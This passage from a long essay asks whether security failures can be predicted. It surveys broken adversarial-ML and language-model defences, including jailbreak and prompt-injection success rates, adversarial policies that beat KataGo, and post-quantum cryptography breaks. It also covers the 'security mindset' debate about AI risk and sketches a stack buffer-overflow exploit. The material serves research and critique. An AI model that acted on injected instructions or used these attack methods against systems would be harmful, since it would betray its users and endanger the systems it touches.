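Some errors were much cruder. In his talk, Carlini described a defence from a top security conference that year. When he ran the designers' own attack, the model's accuracy rose from 92% to about 100%. He reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction should lower it, so he changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

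### Language models

Since 2023 most of this research has moved to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, so that the model acts against that user's interests.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using automated attacks and a contest with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, allowed the attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence would fail, however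 much computation that took. A defence that failed this test might still stop a casual attacker.

Nasr and colleagues think these defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years earlier, because designers mostly reuse fixed lists of old attacks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, is more pessimistic and describes even the problem of small changes to pictures as largely unsolved. A chart in Carlini's talk showed that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off, although researchers had by then written some nine thousand papers on adversarial examples.

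Rando and colleagues give several reasons why language models are harder to defend than image models. An attacker may write anything, so there is no natural limit ε on how much an input can be changed. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Gradients are much less useful for words than for pictures, and people still find the best attacks by hand, so designers cannot simply run a strong automatic test. Carlini said that he could judge an image defence in two days, but he did not think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

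### How often defences failed

| Year of the test | Defences tested | Where they came from | Broken at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | The first seven papers to propose detectors | 10 |
| 2018 | 9 | ICLR 2018 papers with strong claims and no proof | 7 |
| 2020 | 13 | Three leading conferences | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 | Published defences for language models | 12 |
| All | 44 | | 42 |

This is a failure rate of 95%. The choice of defences looks reasonably fair, since Carlini and Wagner chose the earliest detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues state that they reported every defence they initially selected, whatever the result.

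The figure still needs some caution. Carlini worked on all four studies, so they are not independent, and another team might have broken fewer defences. "Broken" ranges from two detectors that still made attacks harder on very simple pictures to defences that did nothing. Athalye and colleagues also left out two ICLR papers that offered proofs. If those two are counted as unbroken, the rate drops to 42 of 46, or 91%.

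### Did anyone predict the breaks?

Every paper that proposes a defence also makes a prediction. Athalye and colleagues advise designers to make precise claims, for example that a model keeps 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker who knows everything about it. A single successful attack can refute such a claim, so it needs no deadline, unlike the warnings that Herley criticised. Most of the designers in the table made claims of this sort that turned out to be wrong.

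Predictions that defences would fail were vaguer. The best-reasoned one appeared in June 2023, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues. The paper reported that the best known text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. But such attacks also failed in test cases where an adversarial input was known to exist, so their low success rate against Vicuna was weak evidence that it was secure. Carlini and colleagues had found it easy to manipulate models that accept pictures as well as text, and they conjectured that better attacks would do the same through text alone.

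Later that year Andy Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published text attacks that worked on a wide range of models. Carlini and Nasr's conjecture, which they had based on a partial attack, was therefore correct, though it had no deadline and they helped to fulfil it themselves.

In a 2024 talk, Carlini predicted that work on language models would be "the repeat of what happened in adversarial machine learning, but worse". In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (January 2025), Williams-King, Le and colleagues wrote that attackers "will continue to win this game until more principled defenses can be created". They argued that attacks take far fewer resources than defences, that an attacker can write anything in ordinary language, and that developers add safety to a model after building it. Anderson had made a similar complaint about operating systems in 1972.

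The results of Nasr and colleagues, nine months later, fit both predictions well. But neither prediction named a date, and the second excluded principled defences. If a defence did hold, someone could call it principled and say that the prediction had never covered it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, gives a 20% chance that somebody solves the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that somebody solves it later and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. "Solved" here means only that attackers cannot in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By Herley's argument, nobody could ever confirm that the problem will never be solved, and the first two outcomes depend on when AI transforms society, which has no specified date.

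In a contest that opened in August 2021, a group of forecasters predicted that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack would reach 70.4% by 30 June 2022. It reached only 66.6%, although AI progressed faster than they expected on the contest's three other measures, none of which involved attackers.

A much simpler method would have worked for language models. By mid-2025 the three earlier studies had broken 30 of 32 defences. Someone who expected the same rate among the next twelve would have predicted about eleven breaks, and there were twelve. None of the warnings above took this form, though such a forecast would have been easy to write. It would have been close to a forecast with no known attack, because the forecaster would have known the general ways people search for attacks but not which would work on which defence.

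### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out a widely used version in 2019, called randomised smoothing. The defender makes thousands of copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, asks the model to label them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot shift the vote by much either. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, the answer cannot change within a distance of

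R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, that allows a change of about 5 steps out of 255 in each. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance of error, which the defender chooses in advance.

Within the distance R, the attacker's skill makes no difference. Williams-King and colleagues make the general point that a theorem stays true however intelligent the opponent is. A prediction that attackers would break every defence would have been wrong about these defences, as long as the attackers stayed within R.

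The protection is narrow and somewhat reduces accuracy. The FAR.AI essay cites DensePure, one of the best certified defences of 2022, which guaranteed a correct answer for 77.8% of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, the share fell to 54.6%. On unaltered pictures DensePure was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. The certificate does not apply if an attacker goes outside the bound by rotating the picture or covering part of it with a patch, just as the proof for seL4 did not cover timing. Language models have no agreed bound, so Rando and colleagues see little hope of defending them on similar principles.

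### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Research on the board game Go complicates the chess argument, in which the stronger player reliably wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play an unchanging version of KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

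The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo loses less often when it searches longer, but it still lost 72% of its games when it searched ten million positions for each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

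One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from records of these games. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of their games. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Wang and colleagues wrote that KataGo had to have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. They had no particular weakness in mind, but they published this reasoning together with their successful attack, as Karger and Schell had done with Multics. They also expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited the flaw used in the attack.

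KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries:

- KataGo's version of May 2024, after well over a year of the extra training, lost 56% of its games to a new adversary even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.
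- Tseng and colleagues put another version through nine rounds in which it and an adversary took turns to improve. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat the result in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, though it did worse when its opponent searched more.
- They also built a professional-level program around a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was to blame. It fell for the ring as well.

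These results support the claim that large systems contain unnoticed flaws, but they count against the assumption that the more capable side will win. The adversary had a great advantage, though, because it could train indefinitely against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses.

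## How many new encryption designs failed, 2016 to 2026

Carlini and his colleagues chose which machine-learning defences to attack, whereas the full list of targets in the American competition for new encryption was public before most of the attacks began.

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the newer public-key method that protects most internet traffic. In 2016 NIST therefore asked cryptographers for post-quantum designs, which run on ordinary computers but should withstand quantum ones. It received 82 proposals and admitted 69 to the first round, according to *A Survey on Code-Based Cryptography* (2022). NIST posted the 69 designs in December 2017 for anyone to attack. Nobody had yet published an attack on most of them, so anyone predicting how many would be broken mostly had to do so without knowing how.

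### Bernstein's count

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted the failures up to 1 November 2023 in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He calls a design broken if somebody has publicly shown that defeating its stated security goal is easier than finding a 128-bit key for the AES cipher by trying every key. NIST had set that difficulty as the minimum for the competition and estimated it at about 2^143 elementary operations. Bernstein judged each design in its original 2017 version, with the smallest parameters that its designers seriously proposed. Where the published evidence was unclear, he counted the design as unbroken.

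| Group | Designs | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one, January 2019 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken then, and selected by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken then, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Some of the attacks on the 21 designs broken in the first round ran very quickly. Attackers recovered a secret from Edon-K in less than a minute and forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. None of the 33 breaks needed a quantum computer.

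The designs that NIST selected failed more often than the ones it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 of the 48 designs would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. He suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the designs NIST selected. His calculation treats the failures as independent, but he warns that they were not. One paper broke four of the selected designs, which all used the same kind of error-correcting code, and another broke two closely related designs. Seven attacks account for all 12 later failures.

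### A forecast from 2017 and its score

In December 2017, a reader could have used the competition that produced AES to estimate how many of the 69 designs would be broken. Cryptanalysts publicly broke about a third of that competition's 15 entries within a year. The same rate among the 69 designs implies 23 breaks, and there had been 21 by January 2019.

The Brier score gives a fuller comparison. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counting a break as 1 and no break as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

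| Chance of a break given to each design | Breaks expected by January 2019 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.25 |
| One third | 23 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 69 | 0.70 |

The 10% forecast matches a view that Bernstein states in order to test, that competent designers will already have removed nearly all the dangers. It did no better than always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster who expected every design to fail did far worse. The base rate estimated the total well, but its Brier score was only slightly better than 0.25 because it did not indicate which designs would fail.

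A forecast based on the early pace would also have been too high. At the rate of the first thirteen months, about 38 of the remaining 48 designs would have been broken by November 2023, but only 12 were. The designs that were easiest to break had been broken first, and cryptanalysts probably paid less attention to those that NIST had dropped.

Bernstein contrasts such counts with a 2021 model by another cryptographer, Daniel Brown. The model assumes that every design is breakable and that the chance of finding the break approaches 100% as people spend more time searching. Breaks confirm the model, but no result can refute it, because each design has its own rate and an unbroken one can always be said to need more time. Herley identified the same problem in security warnings.

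### Objections to the definition

The designs counted as broken here failed in very different ways. EMBLEM is on the list because Bernstein estimates that an attack would take at most 2^136 operations. That is at least 128 times below the minimum, but if the true number is near the top of his range, nobody could carry out the attack. The attack on Giophantus lets an attacker tell encryptions of different messages apart, which its designers had said was impossible, but not read the messages. Only 20 of the 33 designs are on the list because of demonstrated attacks. Counting only those gives a failure rate of 29%, which is a better guide to how often a real attacker could have succeeded, though the 48% rate is a better test of the designers' claims.

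Designers could also repair some of the damage. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) points out that some attacks only weakened a design, and that its designers responded by adjusting the parameters. The original version of Picnic counts as broken, although its designers had a corrected version ready before NIST made its selection. BIG QUAKE and Round2 were broken because of how they used hash functions, which is much easier to fix than a flaw in the underlying mathematics. Still, a testable forecast needs a fixed target, because hardly any design would ever count as broken if its designers could replace it after every attack.

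Other choices make the count too low. *A Survey on Code-Based Cryptography* lists Ramstake as broken, but Bernstein does not. He also gives the benefit of the doubt to designs based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because nobody knows exactly how much computation the attacks on them require. The designers of Kyber, one of these, estimate that attacking its smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations, a range that includes NIST's minimum.

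Bernstein is an interested party. He helped design several of the entries and break at least four others, and he has sued NIST for records of how it made its choices. But he published his data and explained each difference between his tally and another one, so readers can check his count.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two designs survived until 2022 and then collapsed within six months of each other.

Rainbow is a signature scheme from 2005 whose public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns. Anyone who can solve the equations can forge a signature. The owner can solve them easily by using their hidden layered structure. Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, recalls that the cryptanalysis seemed to have stabilized after 2008, until the competition gave people a reason to look again. During the second round, other researchers greatly improved one of the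 known attacks.

Ward Beullens then found a better attack on Rainbow, which had gone unbroken for 17 years and was a finalist in the competition. The attack picks a vector at random, and about one time in sixteen this exposes part of the hidden structure and yields enough linear equations to eliminate most of the unknowns. Against Rainbow's smallest parameters, it recovers the secret key on an ordinary laptop in an average of 53 hours.

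SIKE is based on SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011 as a way for two users to agree on a secret key. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that preserves the way points on the curves add together. Each user's secret is a long chain of small isogenies from a public starting curve to another curve, which the user publishes. Finding the chain from the two curves alone appears to be hard. The best general attack takes about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a large prime. The smallest version of SIKE used a 434-bit prime, so the attack would need about 2^108 steps. But to arrive at the same key, the two users must also publish where their secret chains send certain points.

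*An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover the secret using these extra points. The attack relies on Ernst Kani's theorem about maps between pairs of elliptic curves, published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH. With the theorem and the extra points, an attacker can test each guess about the next part of the chain and so find the secret piece by piece.

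Castryck and Decru posted their paper on the SIKE attack on 30 July 2022, 25 days after NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round. The first version of the attack took about an hour on a single processor core, and a later version took ten minutes. Larger parameters did not protect SIKE, since Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler later broke its largest version in 11 seconds. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break SIKE, according to Queen's University's *Mathematics works in serendipitous ways*.

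Jao called the attack "really unexpected", Gizmodo reported, and Dustin Moody, who helped lead the competition at NIST, told Quanta Magazine that it "came out of the blue" (*‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*). But there had been warnings, and Castryck and Decru (2023), in a conference talk about their attack, listed an earlier attack on users who reuse an SIDH key and another on unusual parameters. *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, in The Quantum Insider, quotes the mathematician Steven Galbraith as saying that the extra points had always been "a potential weakness". For SIKE, as for Rainbow, a careful reader could have forecast the break from a partial attack.

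Both schemes were broken using new mathematics on ordinary computers, so the falling price of computing would not have helped anyone predict the breaks. For Rainbow at least, the many years without a break were also weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because few people had been trying to break it.

### Hybrid encryption

Designers can prepare for a failure like this without knowing which design will fail. In hybrid encryption, two computers agree on one secret by an elliptic-curve method and another by a post-quantum method, then derive the key for their messages from both. An attacker has to break both methods to read the messages. Similarly, with hybrid signatures, the sender signs twice and the recipient checks both.

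Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE together with an elliptic-curve method on real internet connections in 2019. When SIKE was broken, the elliptic-curve method still protected those connections. Nobody is known to be able to break that method without a quantum computer.

If the two parts fail independently, with chances of, say, 25% and 4%, the chance that both fail is 1%. But the parts often run in the same program, so a software flaw in either may give an attacker control of both.

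Some engineers think that the second layer is no longer worth the trouble. Filippo Valsorda wrote in 2026 that hybrid signatures would "only slow us down". That June, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, was deciding whether to endorse using ML-KEM (the standardised form of Kyber) without an elliptic-curve partner for secure web connections. One supporter argued that no known attack exploited ML-KEM's particular structure to beat general attacks on lattices.

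Bernstein replied in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, that a defender should also guard against unknown attacks. He added that the supporter was wrong about the known ones, because a paper from February 2026 had used this structure to make attacks on ML-KEM slightly more efficient. General attacks on lattices had also become faster in October and December 2025. None of these results comes close to breaking ML-KEM, so people who consider only known attacks can reasonably feel safe, but the frequent failure of new designs is a good reason to keep the second layer.

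### How many ML-DSA keys will be breakable?

On 1 June 2026 Bernstein, in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, made one of the few dated, numerical forecasts with no known attack. ML-DSA is a signature standard that NIST published in 2024, based on Dilithium, one of the 69 entries. He estimated how many ML-DSA keys attackers will be able to break in each year from 2027 to 2039 because of software flaws that nobody has found yet. By "break" he means that the attacker can quickly forge a signature on any message. The estimate has four steps:

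1. Programmers will write about 50 ML-DSA libraries of 2,000 to 4,000 lines each, or 100,000 to 200,000 lines of new code.
2. In two older cryptographic libraries, people reported between 0.45 and 1.19 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. That implies 45 to 237 vulnerabilities in the new code, and Bernstein settles on 100, or two per library.
3. About one vulnerability in eight will be severe enough to allow forgery, so a quarter of the libraries will have a severe one when they first appear.
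4. Programmers will fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each year. If half the libraries came out at the start of 2025 and half at the start of 2026, 16% of the older half and 20% of the newer half will still have a severe flaw in 2027, an average of 18%.

The table shows Bernstein's estimates for a well-funded attacker who secretly has a quantum computer from 2029 on. He assumes about a billion keys are in use. Ed25519 is a popular elliptic-curve signature system.

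| Year | Breakable with ML-DSA alone | Breakable with ML-DSA and Ed25519 together |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18%, or 193 million keys | 4.1%, or 44 million keys |
| 2035 | 3.0%, or 32 million keys | 0.9%, or 9 million keys |

To show that the danger is realistic, Bernstein altered an ML-DSA program to repeat a mistake that Dilithium's own designers made in 2017, when their software used the same random values twice. The altered program passes the usual tests, but he could calculate a working key from two of its signatures in one second on a laptop.

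In the same model, an estimated 1.6% of keys would be breakable in 2027 if people kept using only Ed25519. Adding ML-DSA protects against quantum computers but adds new code, and Bernstein assumes that one in five severe flaws lets an attacker bypass the other signature too. He considers the advantage of two signatures over ML-DSA alone robust. Between two signatures and Ed25519 alone, he doesn't recommend one over the other, because small changes to his assumptions reverse the result of that comparison.

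Nobody can directly observe how many keys are breakable, since attackers keep their methods secret. But people will keep finding flaws in today's libraries, and by 2031 it should be clear whether roughly a quarter of those libraries had a severe flaw. The estimate for keys is less certain than the one for libraries, because the true share of breakable keys could be far below 18% if a few carefully maintained libraries produce most of the world's keys. Bernstein also leaves out the effect of AI, which both introduces flaws into code and finds them, and he assumes that nobody breaks the mathematics of ML-DSA.

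### AES and the designs that survive

NIST chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, as the winner of the AES competition in October 2000. Twenty-six years later, no public attack threatens the full cipher. The best known attack on the version with 128-bit keys dates from 2011 and takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is a break in theory but makes no practical difference. AI systems attacked shortened versions of AES in 2026, and the public does not know whether the weaknesses announced that December include one in AES. Anyone who predicted in 2000 that AES would be broken in practice within 25 years was wrong, as far as the public record shows.

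Software that runs AES has been less secure than the cipher itself. NIST and the designers had said that the cipher's table lookups were safe from timing attacks, but researchers later recovered keys by measuring how long the lookups took.

AES has an advantage over all 69 post-quantum entries because it has no public key. Users of a public-key design must publish a key calculated from the secret one, and an attacker can search it for information about the secret. SIKE published points on its two curves as well as the curves themselves, and an attack used those points to recover the secret key. The attack does not seem to work on an older isogeny-based system that publishes no such points.

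A safety margin helps against some attacks but not others. Lattice attacks have improved gradually, and designers have kept ahead of them by using larger lattices. In 2010 cryptographers estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional lattice would take about 2^150 operations. That estimate proved much too high, and ML-KEM uses between 512 and 1,024 dimensions. A safety margin did not protect SIKE, because the new attack remained fast however large the parameters were.

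The failure rate also depended heavily on the kind of mathematics used. Of the 28 unbroken designs that NIST selected in 2019, 12 were based on lattices. By Bernstein's count, none of those 12 had been broken by November 2023, while 10 of the other 16 had. The overall rate of 36% described neither group well, and a forecaster who knew the difference could have made much better predictions. But the survival of the lattice designs is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve, because they share much of their mathematics and a fast attack on lattices in general would probably break most of them together.

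## The security precedent in the debate about AI, 2008 to 2024

The people who brought computer security into the debate about AI argued mostly from the way security professionals think, and seldom from counts of broken ciphers or defences. Schneier described this way of thinking in *The Security Mindset* (2008), a short essay that Yudkowsky and others later quoted.

Schneier's examples come mostly from outside computing. A toy company sold ant farms without ants, and buyers filled in a card with their address to receive the ants by post. A friend was surprised that ants could come in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. When he heard of a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. He called this habit of thinking about how to make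 things fail the security mindset, and contrasted it with good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work.

Schneier also praised a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, then wondered whether a thief could do the same. He thought her analysis was open to quibbles, but that the important thing was to notice the question. The security mindset is therefore a way of generating suspicions, and he did not estimate how many turn out to be correct.

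Some readers objected that every good engineer thinks about failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for floods and lightning, while security professionals plan for someone who causes the failure on purpose. Cahalan added that failures from natural causes are often far more likely.

### Guarding against attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in two fictional dialogues published in November 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why a deliberate attack differs from an accident. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has some 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them made it misbehave, a billion random inputs a second would turn up a bad one about once in 10^2,291 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But an attacker who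 understands the program may be able to construct one directly. Coral adds that a program with no bad inputs would be safe however clever the attacker was.

Yudkowsky calls the easier half of the security mindset "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks whether hiding seven keys would make the scheme practically unbreakable, and Amber admits that this sounds a little silly. Seven keys would cut the risk to one in ten million if a thief had an independent 10% chance of finding each, but the chances are not independent. A thief who has found two keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add almost no protection.

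The harder half is to stop assuming that nobody can read the file. The computer can store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is enough to check what a user types but does not reveal the password. Coral would still protect the file, but only as a second line of defence.

Coral wants designers to write down every assumption behind their belief that a system is safe, without mentioning success or failure. "Nobody can guess the password" might become two statements: every password is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. If both hold, the chance of a correct guess is below one in a thousand. The second statement needs its own support. If the system accepts one guess a second on each connection, and an attacker keeps up 300,000 connections for a month, the attacker gets about 780 billion guesses. People can check each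 of these statements, so observation could refute what was previously a vague claim of safety.

It also lets a critic object without having an exploit. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole. Coral argues for this because a crash proves the designers' beliefs about their own system are false, and nobody knows what else the faulty code might do.

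However, a bad argument for safety does not prove that a system is unsafe. Outsiders in the 1970s had no good argument that the S-boxes in DES were strong, but they were. An entry on LessWrong's *security mindset* page also points out that building a tight argument for safety takes a different mindset from finding holes. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of this debate took place.)

Yudkowsky himself uses the idea in the first dialogue to give design advice. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight. He replied that its safety should not depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement, he said, and stop at a set limit until a programmer approved.

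### Mr Topaz's drones

The second dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, contains an actual prediction. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to start on security once a prototype works. When Amber asks whether people might trick the drones into giving away money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that.

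Coral has not met Mr Topaz or seen his design, but puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, or a 0.0005% chance of success. The same improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%. This is the "logistic success curve" of the title, and Coral argues that advice helps much more when a project already has a reasonable chance.

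Coral makes this forecast without knowing of an attack that would work. She bases it on the builder, arguing that someone who has to be prompted to imagine failure can't build a complicated system that withstands attack. A real forecast of this kind would be testable if it included a launch date and a definition of theft. Commenters proposed paying people to cheat a trial version of the drones as a test. But Mr Topaz is fictional, so the dialogue illustrates how such a forecast might work and gives no evidence that such forecasts come true.

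Coral's number also implies far too much confidence. One commenter asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. Even if attackers had broken all 44 of the machine learning defences described earlier, that record would be statistically compatible with 6% of such defences surviving. To support odds of a million to one from a record alone, she would need about three million similar projects that had all failed.

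The same commenter offered PayPal as a counterexample. Its founders had no idea at first that fraud would be a problem, so on Coral's view the company should have failed, but it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud.

PayPal is a real problem for the claim that security cannot be added later, but it is less relevant to Mr Topaz's case. Its founders had set out to make security software for handheld computers, so they already knew something about security. The company could also survive its early losses and learn from them. Coral allows for a similar case when she asks whether the drones carry little cash and whether the company could repay every customer after a bad day, but Amber says no.

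The commenter also asked whether PayPal co-founder Max Levchin has the security mindset. If Yudkowsky's defenders said yes only because PayPal survived, no success could refute Coral's claim that people without the mindset always fail. They would need a way to identify the mindset before the result is known.

The commenter also cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, much as Little Bird did. Coral had said that designers must build every exposed part robustly, along with everything it touches, but in Qubes security depends mostly on the layer between the compartments. Others replied that the makers of Qubes had put security first from the beginning and sacrificed speed and convenience for it, which is what Coral recommends.

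### A practitioner's version

In 2022 elspood, a pseudonymous security professional, made a similar case in a post also called *Security Mindset*, drawing on more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. One client had a website that let attackers insert their own code into pages that other people would view. Every year elspood reported the flaw, and the client blocked the particular text used in the last attack. The next test then succeeded with different text. The proper repair was to make the site always display user input as plain text.

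Anyone who knew how the client made its repairs could have predicted that another test would succeed, without knowing what text the tester would use. Like Coral, elspood also looks at the people in charge, and says the best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation's software would have was how strongly its leaders supported security work.

The post also contains a nearly testable prediction. elspood thinks probably no more than a few substantial programs could survive a year in which anyone who found a flaw could claim a million dollars. The prediction has a deadline, a reward that determines how hard people will look, and a payout as the measure of success. Testing it would still require a list of programs and a rule about which flaws count. If half of a random sample lasted the year, elspood would be wrong.

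The conclusion about AI goes much further. elspood admits being unable to describe the chain of events by which an AI would cause a disaster, and relies on an intuition formed by watching people fail to secure even simple websites. elspood concludes from this that we should expect "total annihilation" by default from an extremely capable AI whose goals conflict with ours. But a payout requires only one flaw in one program. The retailer TJX, one of elspood's examples, suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered.

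elspood also concedes that the software industry needed many examples of the website flaw before it understood the correct repair, and that people working on AI may not get so many chances. That is a good reason to worry about the defence. It also means that nobody has had twenty years of practice at predicting how such an AI would behave.

### Proof of concept or get out

Some critics, such as the researcher Quintin Pope, reject the comparison because they do not think training an AI resembles fighting an adversary. The pseudonymous writer lc instead criticised it from within the security field. In March 2023, lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* defended "POC || GTFO", a rude slogan that some hackers use, meaning roughly "show us a proof of concept or get out". A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack. "Wordcelism" is a mocking term for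 too much trust in clever words, and alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

lc starts from an argument in Scott Alexander's *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama* (2022). People easily remember times when something changed, and forget the many times when things stayed the same, so vague predictions of change earn more credit than equally vague predictions of stability. Nobody notices a large company that does not suffer an attack this year. A researcher who lists every possible disaster will be praised for the ones that happen, and people will have forgotten the rest within three years. This is the selection bias of published penetration tests, applied to forecasts.

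Chess players call it "seeing ghosts" when they defend against threats that are not on the board. According to lc, this mistake is worse in security because warnings raise researchers' salaries, the field attracts people who already think that security is terrible, and it is too easy to invent an attack that sounds convincing. Beginners are often surprised that their attacks almost work, but lc argues that the attacks fail because competent defenders have anticipated them, not because of bad luck. One example is Rowhammer, in which an attacker reads the same parts of a memory chip so often that neighbouring bits change. By lc's account, such attacks usually fail in practice because of small details that engineers at cloud companies have thought about and most commentators have not.

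### The warning about fingerd

lc illustrates the value of a demonstration with two versions of an imaginary conversation from the 1980s. It concerns fingerd, a program that told people on a network who was using a computer. A security researcher, who once heard someone describe such attacks at a party, warns its developer that the C programming language makes it easy to corrupt memory by accident, and that an attacker might use this to run code on the machine.

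In the first version, the developer asks what such an attack would look like. The researcher guesses that a message too long for its allotted space would overwrite the program's instructions. They agree that the developer will be careful and lock the memory that holds the instructions. Years later, an attack on fingerd brings down most of the internet.

The researcher was right that the program was vulnerable, but locking its instructions was a useless defence. A program keeps temporary data in an area called the stack, along with the address of the instruction to return to when it finishes a subroutine. An attacker can send a message long enough to overwrite that address and make the program jump to code inside the message, without changing the original instructions.

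In the second version, the developer demands a proof of concept, and the researcher spends eight weeks building one. The researcher's sample program sets aside 64 bytes for a password and never checks the length of the input. The return address is four bytes long and starts 800 bytes past the end of that space, so an 868-byte message can overwrite it. The message contains 385 bytes of the attacker's code, preceded by about 400 bytes of instructions that do nothing. The program can jump to any of those instructions and still reach the code. The developer then stops the computer from running anything stored on the stack.

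That would have defeated the researcher's exploit, and both people now understand the problem much better. But in lc's story the internet still goes down, because the attacker thinks of stringing together pieces of code already in the program. The story is loosely based on the worm that Robert Morris released in 1988, which spread partly through a flaw of this kind in fingerd.

lc's own diagnosis of the first version is that both people lacked the security mindset. They should have changed the language or the compiler so that such mistakes could not corrupt memory, which is exactly what Coral would have advised. They do not do so in the second version either. The researcher's original complaint about C already pointed to that repair, and acting on it did not require an exploit. The example therefore supports lc's claim that a correct prediction can come with a useless defence, but it gives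 only partial support to the slogan. A demonstration teaches people about one attack, and they may go on to block only that one.

### Doubting a guarantee and predicting a break

The argument continued in October 2023 in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, whose author had put the chance of a friendly AI above 99.99999%. A commenter called Iceman argued that demanding a proof of concept is the real security mindset, and that people have no good reason to believe in a danger until they have an example of it.

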